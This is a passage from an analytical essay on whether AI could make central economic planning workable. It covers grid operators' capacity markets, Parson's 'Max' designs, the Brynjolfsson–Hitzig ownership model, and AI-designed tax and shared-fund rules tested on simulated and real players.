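Dispatch makes the best use of existing plants, but somebody also has to build enough of them. Very high prices during shortages would in theory pay for plants that run only a few hours a year, but regulators and operators tend to hold those prices down. PJM therefore runs capacity auctions, in which it pays owners to have plants available in a future year. This is much closer to central planning, since PJM forecasts demand and decides how much spare capacity to buy.

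Paying for capacity does not ensure that it works. During a cold snap in early 2014, 22% of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable at the peak. PJM had modelled plant breakdowns as independent of each other, but the cold froze equipment and interrupted gas supplies in many places at once. PJM responded with penalties of about $3,300 for each MWh that a plant failed to deliver in an emergency, compared with an average energy price of $38 per MWh in 2018. The penalties took full effect in 2020.

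Texas had no capacity market and relied on high prices during shortages. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment across the state while demand for heating rose sharply. Texas has few connections to the rest of the country's grid, so it could import little power. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state later counted 246 deaths.

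The cuts probably prevented a complete collapse, which could have left Texas without power for weeks. Only an operator with a view of the whole grid could have ordered them in time. But the pricing software treated disconnected customers as if they no longer wanted power, so the price at times fell to about $1,200 per MWh during the blackout. The state regulator ordered the price up to its $9,000 limit, but a higher price could not restart frozen plants. The independent monitor later said the price had stayed at the limit for about 32 hours too long, at a cost of $16 billion, but the regulator refused to correct it.

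### Data centres that may never open

PJM's capacity auctions now face a different problem, a rapid rise in expected demand from data centres. In July 2026 the auction for the year starting in June 2028 reached its price cap of $325 per MW per day, for a total of $16.4 billion. It still secured 6,831 MW less than PJM needs to meet its reliability standard, which is that shortages should force it to cut customers off no more than once in ten years. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW.

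Data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the cost, according to the market monitor's figures in Howland (2026), *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Many of these data centres do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion in the previous auction, held in December 2025, and that about $6.2 billion of this was for unbuilt data centres.

PJM relies on utilities' forecasts of this demand, and utilities rely on what developers tell them. A developer considering three sites has good reason to request a connection at each. The lower town on the river could likewise exaggerate its needs because it did not bear the cost. PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap left by the July auction. After utilities reduced their forecasts, analysts estimated that PJM might need only 630 MW, as Howland reported in *PJM’s revised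 data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). An optimiser cannot buy the right amount of capacity if demand forecasts can fall that far in a few months.

PJM has proposed making the large users who cause the shortage pay for the special purchase, which would give them a reason to forecast more carefully. It also wants to let new data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their consumption when power is scarce.

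Supporters of markets can blame the shortage on the price cap, which PJM agreed with state governors and FERC to protect consumers and investors. But a high price for one year may not persuade anyone to build a plant that takes decades to pay for itself. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) quotes PJM's conclusion that its present capacity market cannot secure enough supply, partly because it commits to a price for only one year. PJM is now helping large users and generators sign contracts of ten years or more.

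PJM is also working with Google's Tapestry project to use AI to speed up the studies a new plant must pass before it can connect. This could shorten the long queue for connection without giving AI control of the grid. Using AI for dispatch would be riskier, but a sensible arrangement would have AI suggest a plan and conventional software check it against the limits of every line. AI might be most useful for planning under uncertainty. Hogan noted in 2019 that optimising a large grid for many possible futures at once, instead of for one forecast, was still a research topic.

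### Why people tolerate a central operator

A grid operator has considerable power over companies that compete with each other. Before the reforms of the 1990s, utilities owned both plants and transmission lines, and could shut out competitors by refusing to carry their power. Regional operators are non-profits that do not own the plants they dispatch, so they gain nothing by favouring one. They publish their operating rules in detailed manuals. The federal regulator, FERC, must approve changes to market rules, hears complaints about unfair rates and takes comments from the public. Texas is largely outside FERC's authority because its grid does not cross state lines, so a state commission handles most of this oversight there.

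These checks affect what PJM does. In September 2026 FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for the special purchase because of concerns about who would pay, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). PJM delayed the purchase and filed an amended plan in October. In November the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next capacity auction until it removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). Gosplan is unlikely to have faced a public challenge like that from a body whose job was to criticise it.

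However, the monitor can only report and recommend, as the Texas case showed. Published rules are also not enough if outsiders cannot check the models behind them. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, say their team took six months to reconstruct the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their company sells a rival model, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but customers should not have to depend on a private firm to find out whether the official model is sound. An AI coordinator would be even harder to check if its own developers could not explain its decisions.

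### What electricity has that a whole economy lacks

Electricity is unusually easy to plan. One MWh at a given place and time is as good as any other, so an offer needs little more than a quantity and a price, whereas food or a winter coat would need a much longer description. Meters show within minutes whether a plant has delivered, while a factory that meets its target with defective goods may go undetected for months.

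The operator also knows the constraints, because the physics of power lines is well understood and engineers can measure how much each line can carry. Nobody has comparable equations for how a hospital should organise its nurses or how a company should develop a new drug. Auditors can estimate what it costs to burn gas in a turbine, and the cap on offers that protects customers at B relies on such estimates. They would struggle to say what a new design or a skilled repair ought to cost.

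The operator also has a simple goal, which is to meet demand at the lowest cost. It does not have to decide whether electricity matters more than schools, and it can leave most questions of fairness to governments. A coordinator for the whole economy would face those questions constantly.

Even a similar industry such as gas does not need this much central control. Gas flows along a specific pipeline, so a buyer can reserve space on it, as Hogan points out, while electricity spreads over the whole network. Central dispatch is most useful where one person's use immediately affects everyone else's and instruments can measure those effects. Water in a shared river comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but most goods do not. Even in electricity, central optimisation has worked much better for choosing among existing plants than for deciding what to build.

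## Proposals for an economy run by AI

A grid operator handles only one product and still relies on plant owners to state their prices. In *Max*, Parson (2020), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers an AI that would run a whole economy. He assumes that the AI, which he calls Max, has free and unlimited computing power, so Shalizi's thousand-year calculation is no longer an obstacle. Max would still need data, which Parson considers the weakest part of the thought experiment.

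Max controls production but not consumption. People choose what to buy, partly because Parson thinks this freedom is too important to give up and partly so that Max can use their choices to learn what they want. Goods remain scarce, so they still have prices and shoppers have limited budgets. Some people still work, and firms still exist, with human or AI managers.

Parson hopes that Max could improve on markets by making firms pay for harm to outsiders, such as pollution, and by stopping firms from using monopoly power to overcharge.

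### Three designs for Max

"Quantity Max" works like Gosplan with a perfect computer, delivering materials and workers to each firm and telling it how much to produce. Parson rejects this design because of what managers could do, not because Max would lack data. A manager with a quota and no prices can still cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers wherever Max cannot see. Max could dictate more of what happens inside the firm, but then the manager would have little purpose. Replacing managers with separate AIs would not fully solve the problem, because those AIs might have aims of their own.

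"Price Max" sets the price of everything, and firms decide what to buy and make. This is Lange's proposal, extended to wages and consumer goods. Firms keep enough of their profits to give managers a reason to look for cheaper inputs and better methods. But Max can calculate the right prices only if it has information about what resources exist, how firms could use them and what people want. It also has to suppress black markets. If it succeeds, its prices are roughly those that a competitive market would have produced anyway. Parson compares this to the character in a Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

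Parson's favourite proposal is "Pigovian Max", named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing externalities. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax or subsidy that reflects the trade's effect on everyone else, and shows the buyer and seller the total before they commit. Most goods might need little or no adjustment, while fossil fuels and toxic chemicals would need a large one.

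After trading, the two towns on the river use all 120 units of water, and the last unit is worth $60 to each town. Suppose every unit they take costs the fishers on the lake $80. Max charges the towns $80 a unit, so they stop taking water worth less than that to them. The upper town cuts its use from 40 units to 20, and the lower town from 80 to 60. Together, the towns give up water worth $2,800 to them, and the fishers gain $3,200.

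Max does not need data on what water is worth to either town, but it does need a figure for the harm, here $80, which no market supplies. Parson expects Max to estimate such harms from scientific data and surveys better than regulators do today. Alternatively, voters could decide that 40 units must reach the lake, and Max would only have to find the charge that achieves this.

The main advantage of the third design is that it relies mostly on the market to find prices. It also interferes less with people's freedom, since it resembles a sales tax more than a command. However, it saves less effort than it first appears to. Max still has to examine deals in which one side knows much more than the other or a firm has no real competitors. Parson also warns that people may manipulate the initial price if they know Max will adjust it. For example, two firms that expect a subsidy could report a sale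 that never took place. Max might then have to calculate some market prices itself.

### What Parson leaves open

Parson thinks most of the data on production probably exist already, because firms like Amazon use algorithms to coordinate huge operations. But Amazon collects much of its data from warehouses it owns, while Max would depend on data from firms that could gain by misleading it. Parson assumes that sensors, penalties and well-designed disclosure rules can keep this problem manageable, but calls this "a contestable assumption".

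Companies can use consumer data to predict what people will buy, but people sometimes buy things they regret. Parson suggests giving each person an AI assistant, "Mini-Max", which would learn what its owner wants on reflection and pass on only what Max needs. This could protect privacy, but if Max used these reports to decide who pays less, people would have a reason to teach their assistants to exaggerate.

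Max could also set a separate price adjustment for every buyer and seller. It could charge poor buyers less, or tax part of the gain from each trade without discouraging any trade. To do that, Max would have to know the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, people have reason to misstate both numbers, so the idea works only if Max can learn them in a way that people can't influence. Parson also worries that a system able to price each person separately could penalise people for being grumpy or holding unpopular religious beliefs.

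Innovation was a weakness of earlier planned economies. Parson suggests that Max could reward firms for trying small variations, award prizes for inventions, or do research itself. Parson is fairly confident about small variations but much less so about larger changes. A very productive Max might discourage human inventors, and Parson also fears that a society with less friction and dissatisfaction would produce fewer new social and political ideas.

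Somebody must also choose Max's goal. Parson reduces this choice to four main numbers: how much to penalize inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh material consumption against goods such as a healthy environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly selected citizens could set them. Four numbers would be easier to debate than the millions of weights in a national plan. But many technical steps lie between those numbers and the price of water, and anyone who could secretly influence these steps could become very rich. Parson recommends transparency, vigilance and a right of appeal, but does not claim that these would be enough.

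According to the essay, no country is likely to adopt Max by an ordinary political decision without a severe economic crisis. One smaller version, "Capital Max", would only allocate investment or adjust its price, and would compete with private investors. It would be much easier to test and abandon.

### When headquarters should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start with a single business, rather than the whole economy as Parson does. In a chain with a headquarters and two cafés, for example, each café's manager can put in effort that no contract could fully describe, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Headquarters and the two managers first agree who owns the cafés, then decide how much effort to make, and finally divide the earnings. They all make too little effort, because each bears the full burden of it but receives only part of what it produces.

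The model divides earnings with the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing what a group produces. Each party receives the average of what it adds when the three parties join the business one at a time, taken over every possible order. A manager joins last in one third of the orders and second, just after headquarters, in one sixth. In the other half, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, because the model does not let the two managers cooperate without headquarters.

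Let g be the value of a little more effort from the manager when everyone has joined. Let v be its value when the manager works with headquarters and one café. As before, λ (the coordination multiplier) is the factor by which joint direction raises v, and α (local autonomy) is the fraction of v that a manager who owns the café could produce alone. The manager's reward for the extra effort is then:

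- g/3 + λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- g/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

The first formula has no third part because a manager without a café can't earn anything alone. It gives the larger reward when λ is greater than 1 + 3α (1.6 if α is 0.2), the condition given earlier. Headquarters also puts in more effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better even if λ is below this threshold.

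Suppose v is $60 and α is 0.2. This table shows the manager's reward, leaving out g/3, which is the same in every case:

| Situation | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Joint direction doubles the value of effort (λ = 2) | $20 | $16 |
| Joint direction adds 30% (λ = 1.3) | $13 | $16 |
| Headquarters cannot acquire the managers' knowledge | $10 | $16 |

The last row represents Hayek's argument. Each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, so owning both cafés doesn't help headquarters unless both managers take part. As a result, the manager's reward no longer includes the benefit of joint direction. Local ownership is always better in this case, because owning the cafés no longer gives headquarters any extra reason to make an effort, and managers who don't own their cafés can no longer choose to work alone.

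AI can reverse this result by making the knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, learn from recordings of experts at work and find patterns that no one has noticed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, one of the first two rows applies. If λ is 2, central ownership is better. If λ is 1.3, the managers would still work harder as owners, and whether central ownership is better depends on how much the extra effort from headquarters is worth. AI could also give a café manager expertise that only headquarters used to have.

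Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add a limit on attention. Suppose there are N similar managers, but headquarters can keep track of only K cafés. Central ownership is better if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés with an α of 0.2, λ must be above about 12 if headquarters can follow 10 of them, 2.4 if it can follow 50, and 1.2 if it can follow all 100. A shortage of attention could therefore justify local control even if headquarters could obtain every fact it wanted. AI eases this shortage because it can read far more reports than any executive.

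Nobody has measured λ or α for a real economy, so the model shows which factors matter but not whether central ownership works better. It also implies that central ownership can discourage learning. In the table's second row, a manager's reward for learning about the neighbourhood drops from $16 to $13 when headquarters takes over. AI may copy what managers know today and leave them with less reason to learn anything new.

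Another limit is that the café chain buys its coffee and hires its staff in markets. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside firms works only because markets outside them supply prices. If so, even a very large and successful chain would be weak evidence about an economy without markets.

### Have firms become more centralised?

In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers there decided what each shop would stock, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount.

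Large retailers have also gained market share. The four largest had less than 15% of US retail sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received over half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that spend more on information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

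This fits the prediction but is a weak test of it. Most of the growth happened before recent AI, and mergers or cheap imports could explain some of it. Market share also doesn't show who makes decisions inside a firm. The two chains are better evidence of that, but they are only two cases. A stronger test would compare how much freedom local managers had before and after their firms adopted AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that favour local control. People still have an advantage in rare situations with little data, and in work that depends on touch or on reading a face. Some decisions also can't wait for a distant controller. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover must make some decisions itself, and a trading program on Earth may need to react within milliseconds. Laws may require a human decision, and many people would want a human judge even if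 an AI were just as accurate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to shrink, but better technology would not necessarily change the laws or what people want.

### The dispute of 2026

Martin Sandbu suggested in an August 2026 Financial Times article that AI could do without prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost" (quoted by Streetwise Professor). His evidence includes the success of algorithms that guess what people like.

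Craig Pirrong, the economist who writes the Streetwise Professor blog, replied that such guesses cover only a small part of what a planner would need. An AI might predict which car someone will buy, but it would struggle to predict how much leisure that person would give up to afford it, and that amount may change from day to day. Workers find better ways to use a machine and never write them down. Firms already have trouble finding out what their own employees know, and Pirrong sees no reason why an AI would find it easy.

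Pirrong's best objection is that an AI planner would destroy its own source of information. AI learns about costs and preferences from records of what people bought and sold. If the AI made those decisions instead, there would be no new records. Ova (2026) makes the same argument in *Crisis without Collapse*.

This is a serious problem for a planner that replaces every market, but not for every AI coordinator. Under Price Max, people would still shop with limited budgets, so Max would see what they chose. It would lose the prices that firms negotiate with each other for machines and materials, which were the ones Mises cared about. Pigovian Max would keep those too. The food banks' bids were also informative, although their currency was worthless elsewhere, because a food bank that spent its shares on cereal had fewer left for anything else. A coordinator can work without ordinary money,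 but it needs people to make choices that require giving something up.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint from February 2026, argues that AI has a "derivative knowledge problem". AI models learn patterns from data that markets produced, but those data don't include each resource's opportunity cost, the value of its best alternative use. According to the preprint, only competitive bidding can reveal opportunity costs. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, on the blog Knowledge Problem, Lynne Kiesling also argues that computing is not enough, because opportunity costs depend on what people care about.

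This goes too far as a general claim. Kantorovich's shadow prices are opportunity costs, and he calculated them without any bidding. He needed honest data and an agreed objective. The objection is therefore much stronger as a claim that planners can't get those data than as a claim that no computer could calculate the costs. The preprint also examines 127 AI companies from 2022 to 2024 and finds that changes of direction and dependence on a model provider helped predict which survived. These companies all operated in markets, so the findings aren't evidence of how well a planner would have done.

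### Objections that better AI could answer

The size of the calculation has become a much weaker objection to central planning. Ova considers a plan with 10 billion variables and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. The calculation would take about 3 billion years if computing time rose as the 3.5 power of the number of variables, as in Shalizi's essay, but about six days under the best theoretical bound that Ova cites. Fixed costs and uncertainty about the future would make a real plan far harder to calculate, but a planner would only need a good approximation, since markets do not find the perfect answer either.

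AI may also acquire a lot of knowledge that people can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars can now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026) concedes this example but argues that business judgement is different. It describes a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something but can't list the clues. On this view, the manager's skill depends on years of local experience and on having something to lose.

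That may be true, but it is a prediction about what AI can learn, which banks could test. They could record meetings with borrowers, ask both a manager and an AI who will repay, and compare the predictions with what happens. If the AI did as well, it would not matter much whether it understood the borrower in the same way. The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek here, saying that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in DBx 2026).

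Tacit, local, fleeting and private knowledge pose different problems. Better models could learn more tacit knowledge. Sensors could capture more local and fleeting facts, which would also weaken Pirrong's objection that AI is limited to old training data. Knowledge that someone has a reason to keep private is harder to get.

### Objections that would remain

Ova regards getting honest information as the main obstacle and argues that better hardware would not remove it. If the planner discourages exaggeration by making people give up more when they claim more, it has reintroduced a kind of price. Sensors help only with facts that people can't influence, which leaves out much of what people want and are able to do. Ova says the argument would fail if someone discovered a way to learn people's true preferences without making them choose within a limited budget.

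A more capable AI also could not settle how much inequality to accept. It could improve the debate by predicting the effects of each of Parson's four numbers, but people would still disagree about which effects they wanted.

The most difficult objection concerns information that does not exist yet. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, Daron Acemoglu argued that Hayek was as interested in how people create information as in how they use it. When an entrepreneur opens a shop in an unusual location, others can learn something from the result that no database contained before. Some people on the left now see the debate this way too. STICERD's announcement of a lecture by Evgeny Morozov, *Socialism after AI* (2026), says that the argument moved long ago from calculation to creativity and experimentation.

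The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman as an example. Sony launched it in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. The Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman. But Morita's observation was also data, and an AI could have made the same guess. Morita also overruled his own company, so the decision was hardly decentralised within the firm. The market let him try the idea without asking a national planner, and it left customers free to ignore the product.

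An AI coordinator could run experiments too. It would have to make real products and offer them to real people, because predicted demand may not turn into sales. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, raises the harder question of who decides which ideas to test. Suppose ten investors judge a strange new product independently, and each has a 10% chance of backing it. There is a 65% chance that at least one will. To give the product the same chance, a single AI would need to be more than six times as likely to back it as any one investor. Real investors follow fashions, so the advantage of having many is smaller, and they also waste money on a lot of bad ideas. A coordinator could imitate them by giving separate budgets to many independent teams, but it would have to let those teams spend money on ideas it thought were wrong.

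A market does not guarantee independent judgement either. Acemoglu notes that the companies leading AI development are in the business of centralising information, and that much of humanity could get its information from the same model. If all ten investors followed one AI's advice, the strange product's chances would depend on that AI's judgement alone. Acemoglu concludes that decentralisation may now need regulation to protect it, although people have used Hayek's argument against regulation for decades.

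## Allocation rules designed by AI, tested in simulation and on people

No country has tried anything like Parson's Max. On a much smaller scale, researchers have used AI to design rules for taxing income or sharing a common fund, and have tested some of those rules on people playing for money. In these studies, the AI decides who receives what, while the participants choose how much to work or contribute.

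Researchers first simulate a group of participants. An AI then tries out rules on them, using reinforcement learning to find rules that produce a higher score, such as a larger total income. The researchers then test the best rule on real people. Simulation lets the AI try far more rules than any government could, but a rule that works on simulated people may fail on real ones, so much depends on how the researchers model behaviour. Some assume that everyone pursues their own gain, while others train simulated players to imitate the recorded behaviour of real people.

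### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used an AI planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. Workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, and more skilled workers earned more from each house. The planner, which had data on incomes but not skills, set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Each worker learned to balance after-tax income against effort. The planner learned to raise the product of total income and a measure of equality, so a tax that made everyone equally poor would score badly.

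Zheng and colleagues found that the AI's tax rates scored 16% higher than those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and how much less people earn when taxes rise. The journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), reports a gain of 12% in a world with four workers. The researchers also tested the AI in a much simpler economy, where Saez's formula gives the best possible rates, and the AI arrived at the same rates. The formula does worse in the larger simulation because it doesn't account for how workers affect one another, for example through trade.

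Some simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 60. The AI's tax rates still outperformed the other tax systems, but the simulation did not let workers hide income or move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the ranking of the tax systems holds only if people respond solely in ways the model includes, and that it also depends on how welfare is measured.

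In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested one of the AI's tax schedules on people recruited online. Two batches of 58 and 57 participants played 125 five-minute games in groups of four, for $5 plus a bonus of up to $10. The researchers had to remove trading because they could not make it easy enough to use. They also cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people produced less than the simulated workers.

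On the main score, the AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's formula and significantly better than having no taxes, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. On a second measure, which gives more weight to poorer players, the AI's schedule beat all the alternatives. Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. Zheng and colleagues call the results encouraging but do not recommend the schedule for a real economy.

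Later studies use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to simulate both the workers and the planner. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated workers different incomes and personalities, based partly on US census data. One worker, for example, was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resented high taxes. The planner's tax schedule raised social welfare by 93% compared with current US federal rates, but a schedule found by systematically searching similar ones raised it by 114%.

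These figures are weak evidence about real taxes because a language model judged whether each worker was satisfied, and a judgment of dissatisfaction could halve that worker's utility. When Karten and colleagues let three workers elect the planner, two kept voting for each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

The choice of goal can matter more than the choice of AI. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model planned tax policy using a simulator that had learned how an economy responds. Its only goal was economic output, and it scored 6.1% higher than the same approach without the simulator. It generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. The planner in *The AI Economist*, which was also rewarded for equality, set a higher top rate than Saez's formula did. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta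 and Agarwal (2026) put a language model inside six economic simulators to judge its policies by their effects rather than by how sensible they sounded. This is a better test, but the effects are only as realistic as the simulators.

### A rule that players voted for

Researchers can avoid choosing the goal themselves by letting participants vote. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI at DeepMind to design a rule that people would vote for.

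In their game, one player receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive the same or less. Each player decides how many coins to pay into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the four players. If the rule is equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin paid in, so each player gains by keeping everything, although all four would do better if they all paid in.

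Suppose the poorer players have 4 coins each and pay in all of them, while the richer player pays in 5 out of 10. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Here is how three familiar principles would divide it:

| The fund is divided | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to the coins each paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins each paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

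Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, people paid in less and less as the game went on. The second rule rewards contributions but preserves the initial inequality. The third helps poorer players, but richer players did not learn to pay in more under it.

Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to imitate how people had contributed and voted in earlier games, then trained the AI to win the simulated players' votes. Its rule resembled the third principle, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

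In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the three principles, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second principle and 54.5% against the third. When starting amounts were most unequal, it got 47.4% against the third principle, a result not reliably different from a tie. A rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

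Another experiment shows why the simulated players need to behave like people. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, its rule paid mostly the poorer ones. When real people played, the richer players, who started with 10 coins, soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer ones. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one based on human behaviour. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular.

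Koster and colleagues also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 63.3% preferred the AI. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. This is a rare direct comparison between an AI and people doing the same allocation job, but the referees were not experts and had far less practice than the AI.

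A rule that wins votes can still be unfair to some people, and Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They also reject "AI government", arguing that AI should help develop policies and elected people should decide whether to adopt them.

### A shared pool that can run dry

The fund in that game started again from zero every round, whereas in a fishery or an underground water reserve, what people take today affects how much will be there tomorrow. Some of the same researchers studied this problem next, in experiments with 4,952 participants. They describe the experiments in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal as *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025).

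Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. Each round, a rule gives each player some units, and the players decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool holds at most 200, and the game ends if the pool is empty. If a rule hands out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 to refill the pool and can keep the other 57.

The first experiment had 160 groups, 40 for each of four rules. Under equal shares, players could take without giving back, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. A second rule gave players units in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, so anyone who returned nothing once received nothing from then on. This rule kept the pool going in 60% of groups, but never with all four players active. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of groups.

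The fourth rule came from an AI trained on simulated players to maximise the total people kept. Players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of groups, and in 55% of those, all four players were still active. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises towards 1 as the money goes to fewer people.

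The AI shared units fairly equally when the pool was full, but when the pool was low, it favoured players who gave units back. If players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Without a penalty, the pool would have run down, but a permanent ban would have removed players who might contribute later.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. If the pool contains R units, a player receives:

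w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of all units returned last round), where w = (R/200)²²

With 200 units in the pool, w is 1 and everyone gets 50, including a player who returned nothing last time. With 190 units, w is about 0.32 and that player gets about 15. The player gets about 4 with 180 units and almost nothing with 100. A player who has lost access therefore gets another chance once the others have refilled the pool. In simulations, rules that let people back in earlier did worse, because the offers were too small for a returning player to contribute much.

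In a second experiment, the simple rule and the AI produced about the same total, and the simple rule divided it more equally. Koster and colleagues then retrained the AI on data from all the earlier games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The retrained AI produced a somewhat larger total but divided it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The researchers had explained the simple rule to them in advance, which may account for some of its popularity, but being easy to explain is also an advantage.

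This suggests a safer way to use AI in allocation. The AI can search for a good policy, and people can then work out why it succeeds and adopt a rule they understand. People can run such a rule without AI, so nobody has to give an AI lasting control over the pool. The approach will work less well where the best policy depends on too many details for a short formula to capture.

Real resources also overlap. A farmer may share a canal with some neighbours and a well with others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates networks in which everyone shares one pool with all their neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. In the model, people whose resources fall too low cannot contribute.

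Equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional shares kept about half of the participants cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. An AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Oin and colleagues found a simpler rule that did almost as well on uneven networks. It protects participants with few connections from falling into poverty, rewards contributions from those with an average number, and spreads resources away from those with the most. However, all the participants were simulated and changed their behaviour according to a fixed formula. Real people can act differently, as the blocked paths in the tax experiment show.

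### What half-hour games leave out

In both of DeepMind's games, the AI could see exactly what each player had received and contributed, so the games avoided the problem of private information that caused so much trouble for Soviet planners and for the two towns on the river. The experiments test whether people contribute more under a given rule, but not whether they would report their resources honestly. A useful next experiment would let players misreport how many coins they started with.

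The stakes were also small. The voting game paid up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the shared-pool game about £15 an hour. A farmer who could lose a year's harvest would try much harder to find loopholes, and might hire a lawyer or use an AI agent to help. Players in the tax game were also told not to communicate, while farmers on the same canal can easily make a secret agreement.

People had little time to adapt. Koster and colleagues partly addressed this in a fourth experiment, in which 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained AI or the proportional rule. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule, which is good evidence that the AI's success did not depend on confusing beginners. But three games is still much less time than the years Soviet managers had to learn how their targets worked.

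The goods never changed either. Players could build more houses or return more units, but not invent a better house or find a way to make the pool grow faster. These games therefore cannot test Hayek's argument about how people discover new products and methods.

Even when people voted, the researchers still shaped the goal by deciding who could vote and which rules to offer. In the shared-pool game, they chose the total amount kept as the goal. The extra inequality under the retrained AI was a side effect of that choice, and a different goal might have led to a different policy.

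### A simulated planner against simulated markets

None of these experiments compares a planner with a market in which people trade. Fernández Salguero's simulation, described earlier, makes that comparison, and its planner easily beat both markets on a score that combined eleven kinds of harm. The planner also won in five further test worlds and in all 100 that Fernández Salguero generated later, although extra runs cannot correct any bias that all the runs share.

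Fernández Salguero identifies several such biases. Because only the planner used the table of inputs, firms in the markets could make steel without buying coal. That made production easier for them, but they also could not respond to what other industries needed.

About 41% of sectors had no firm because the program assigned 140 firms to 150 sectors at random. On average, that leaves this many empty:

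150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

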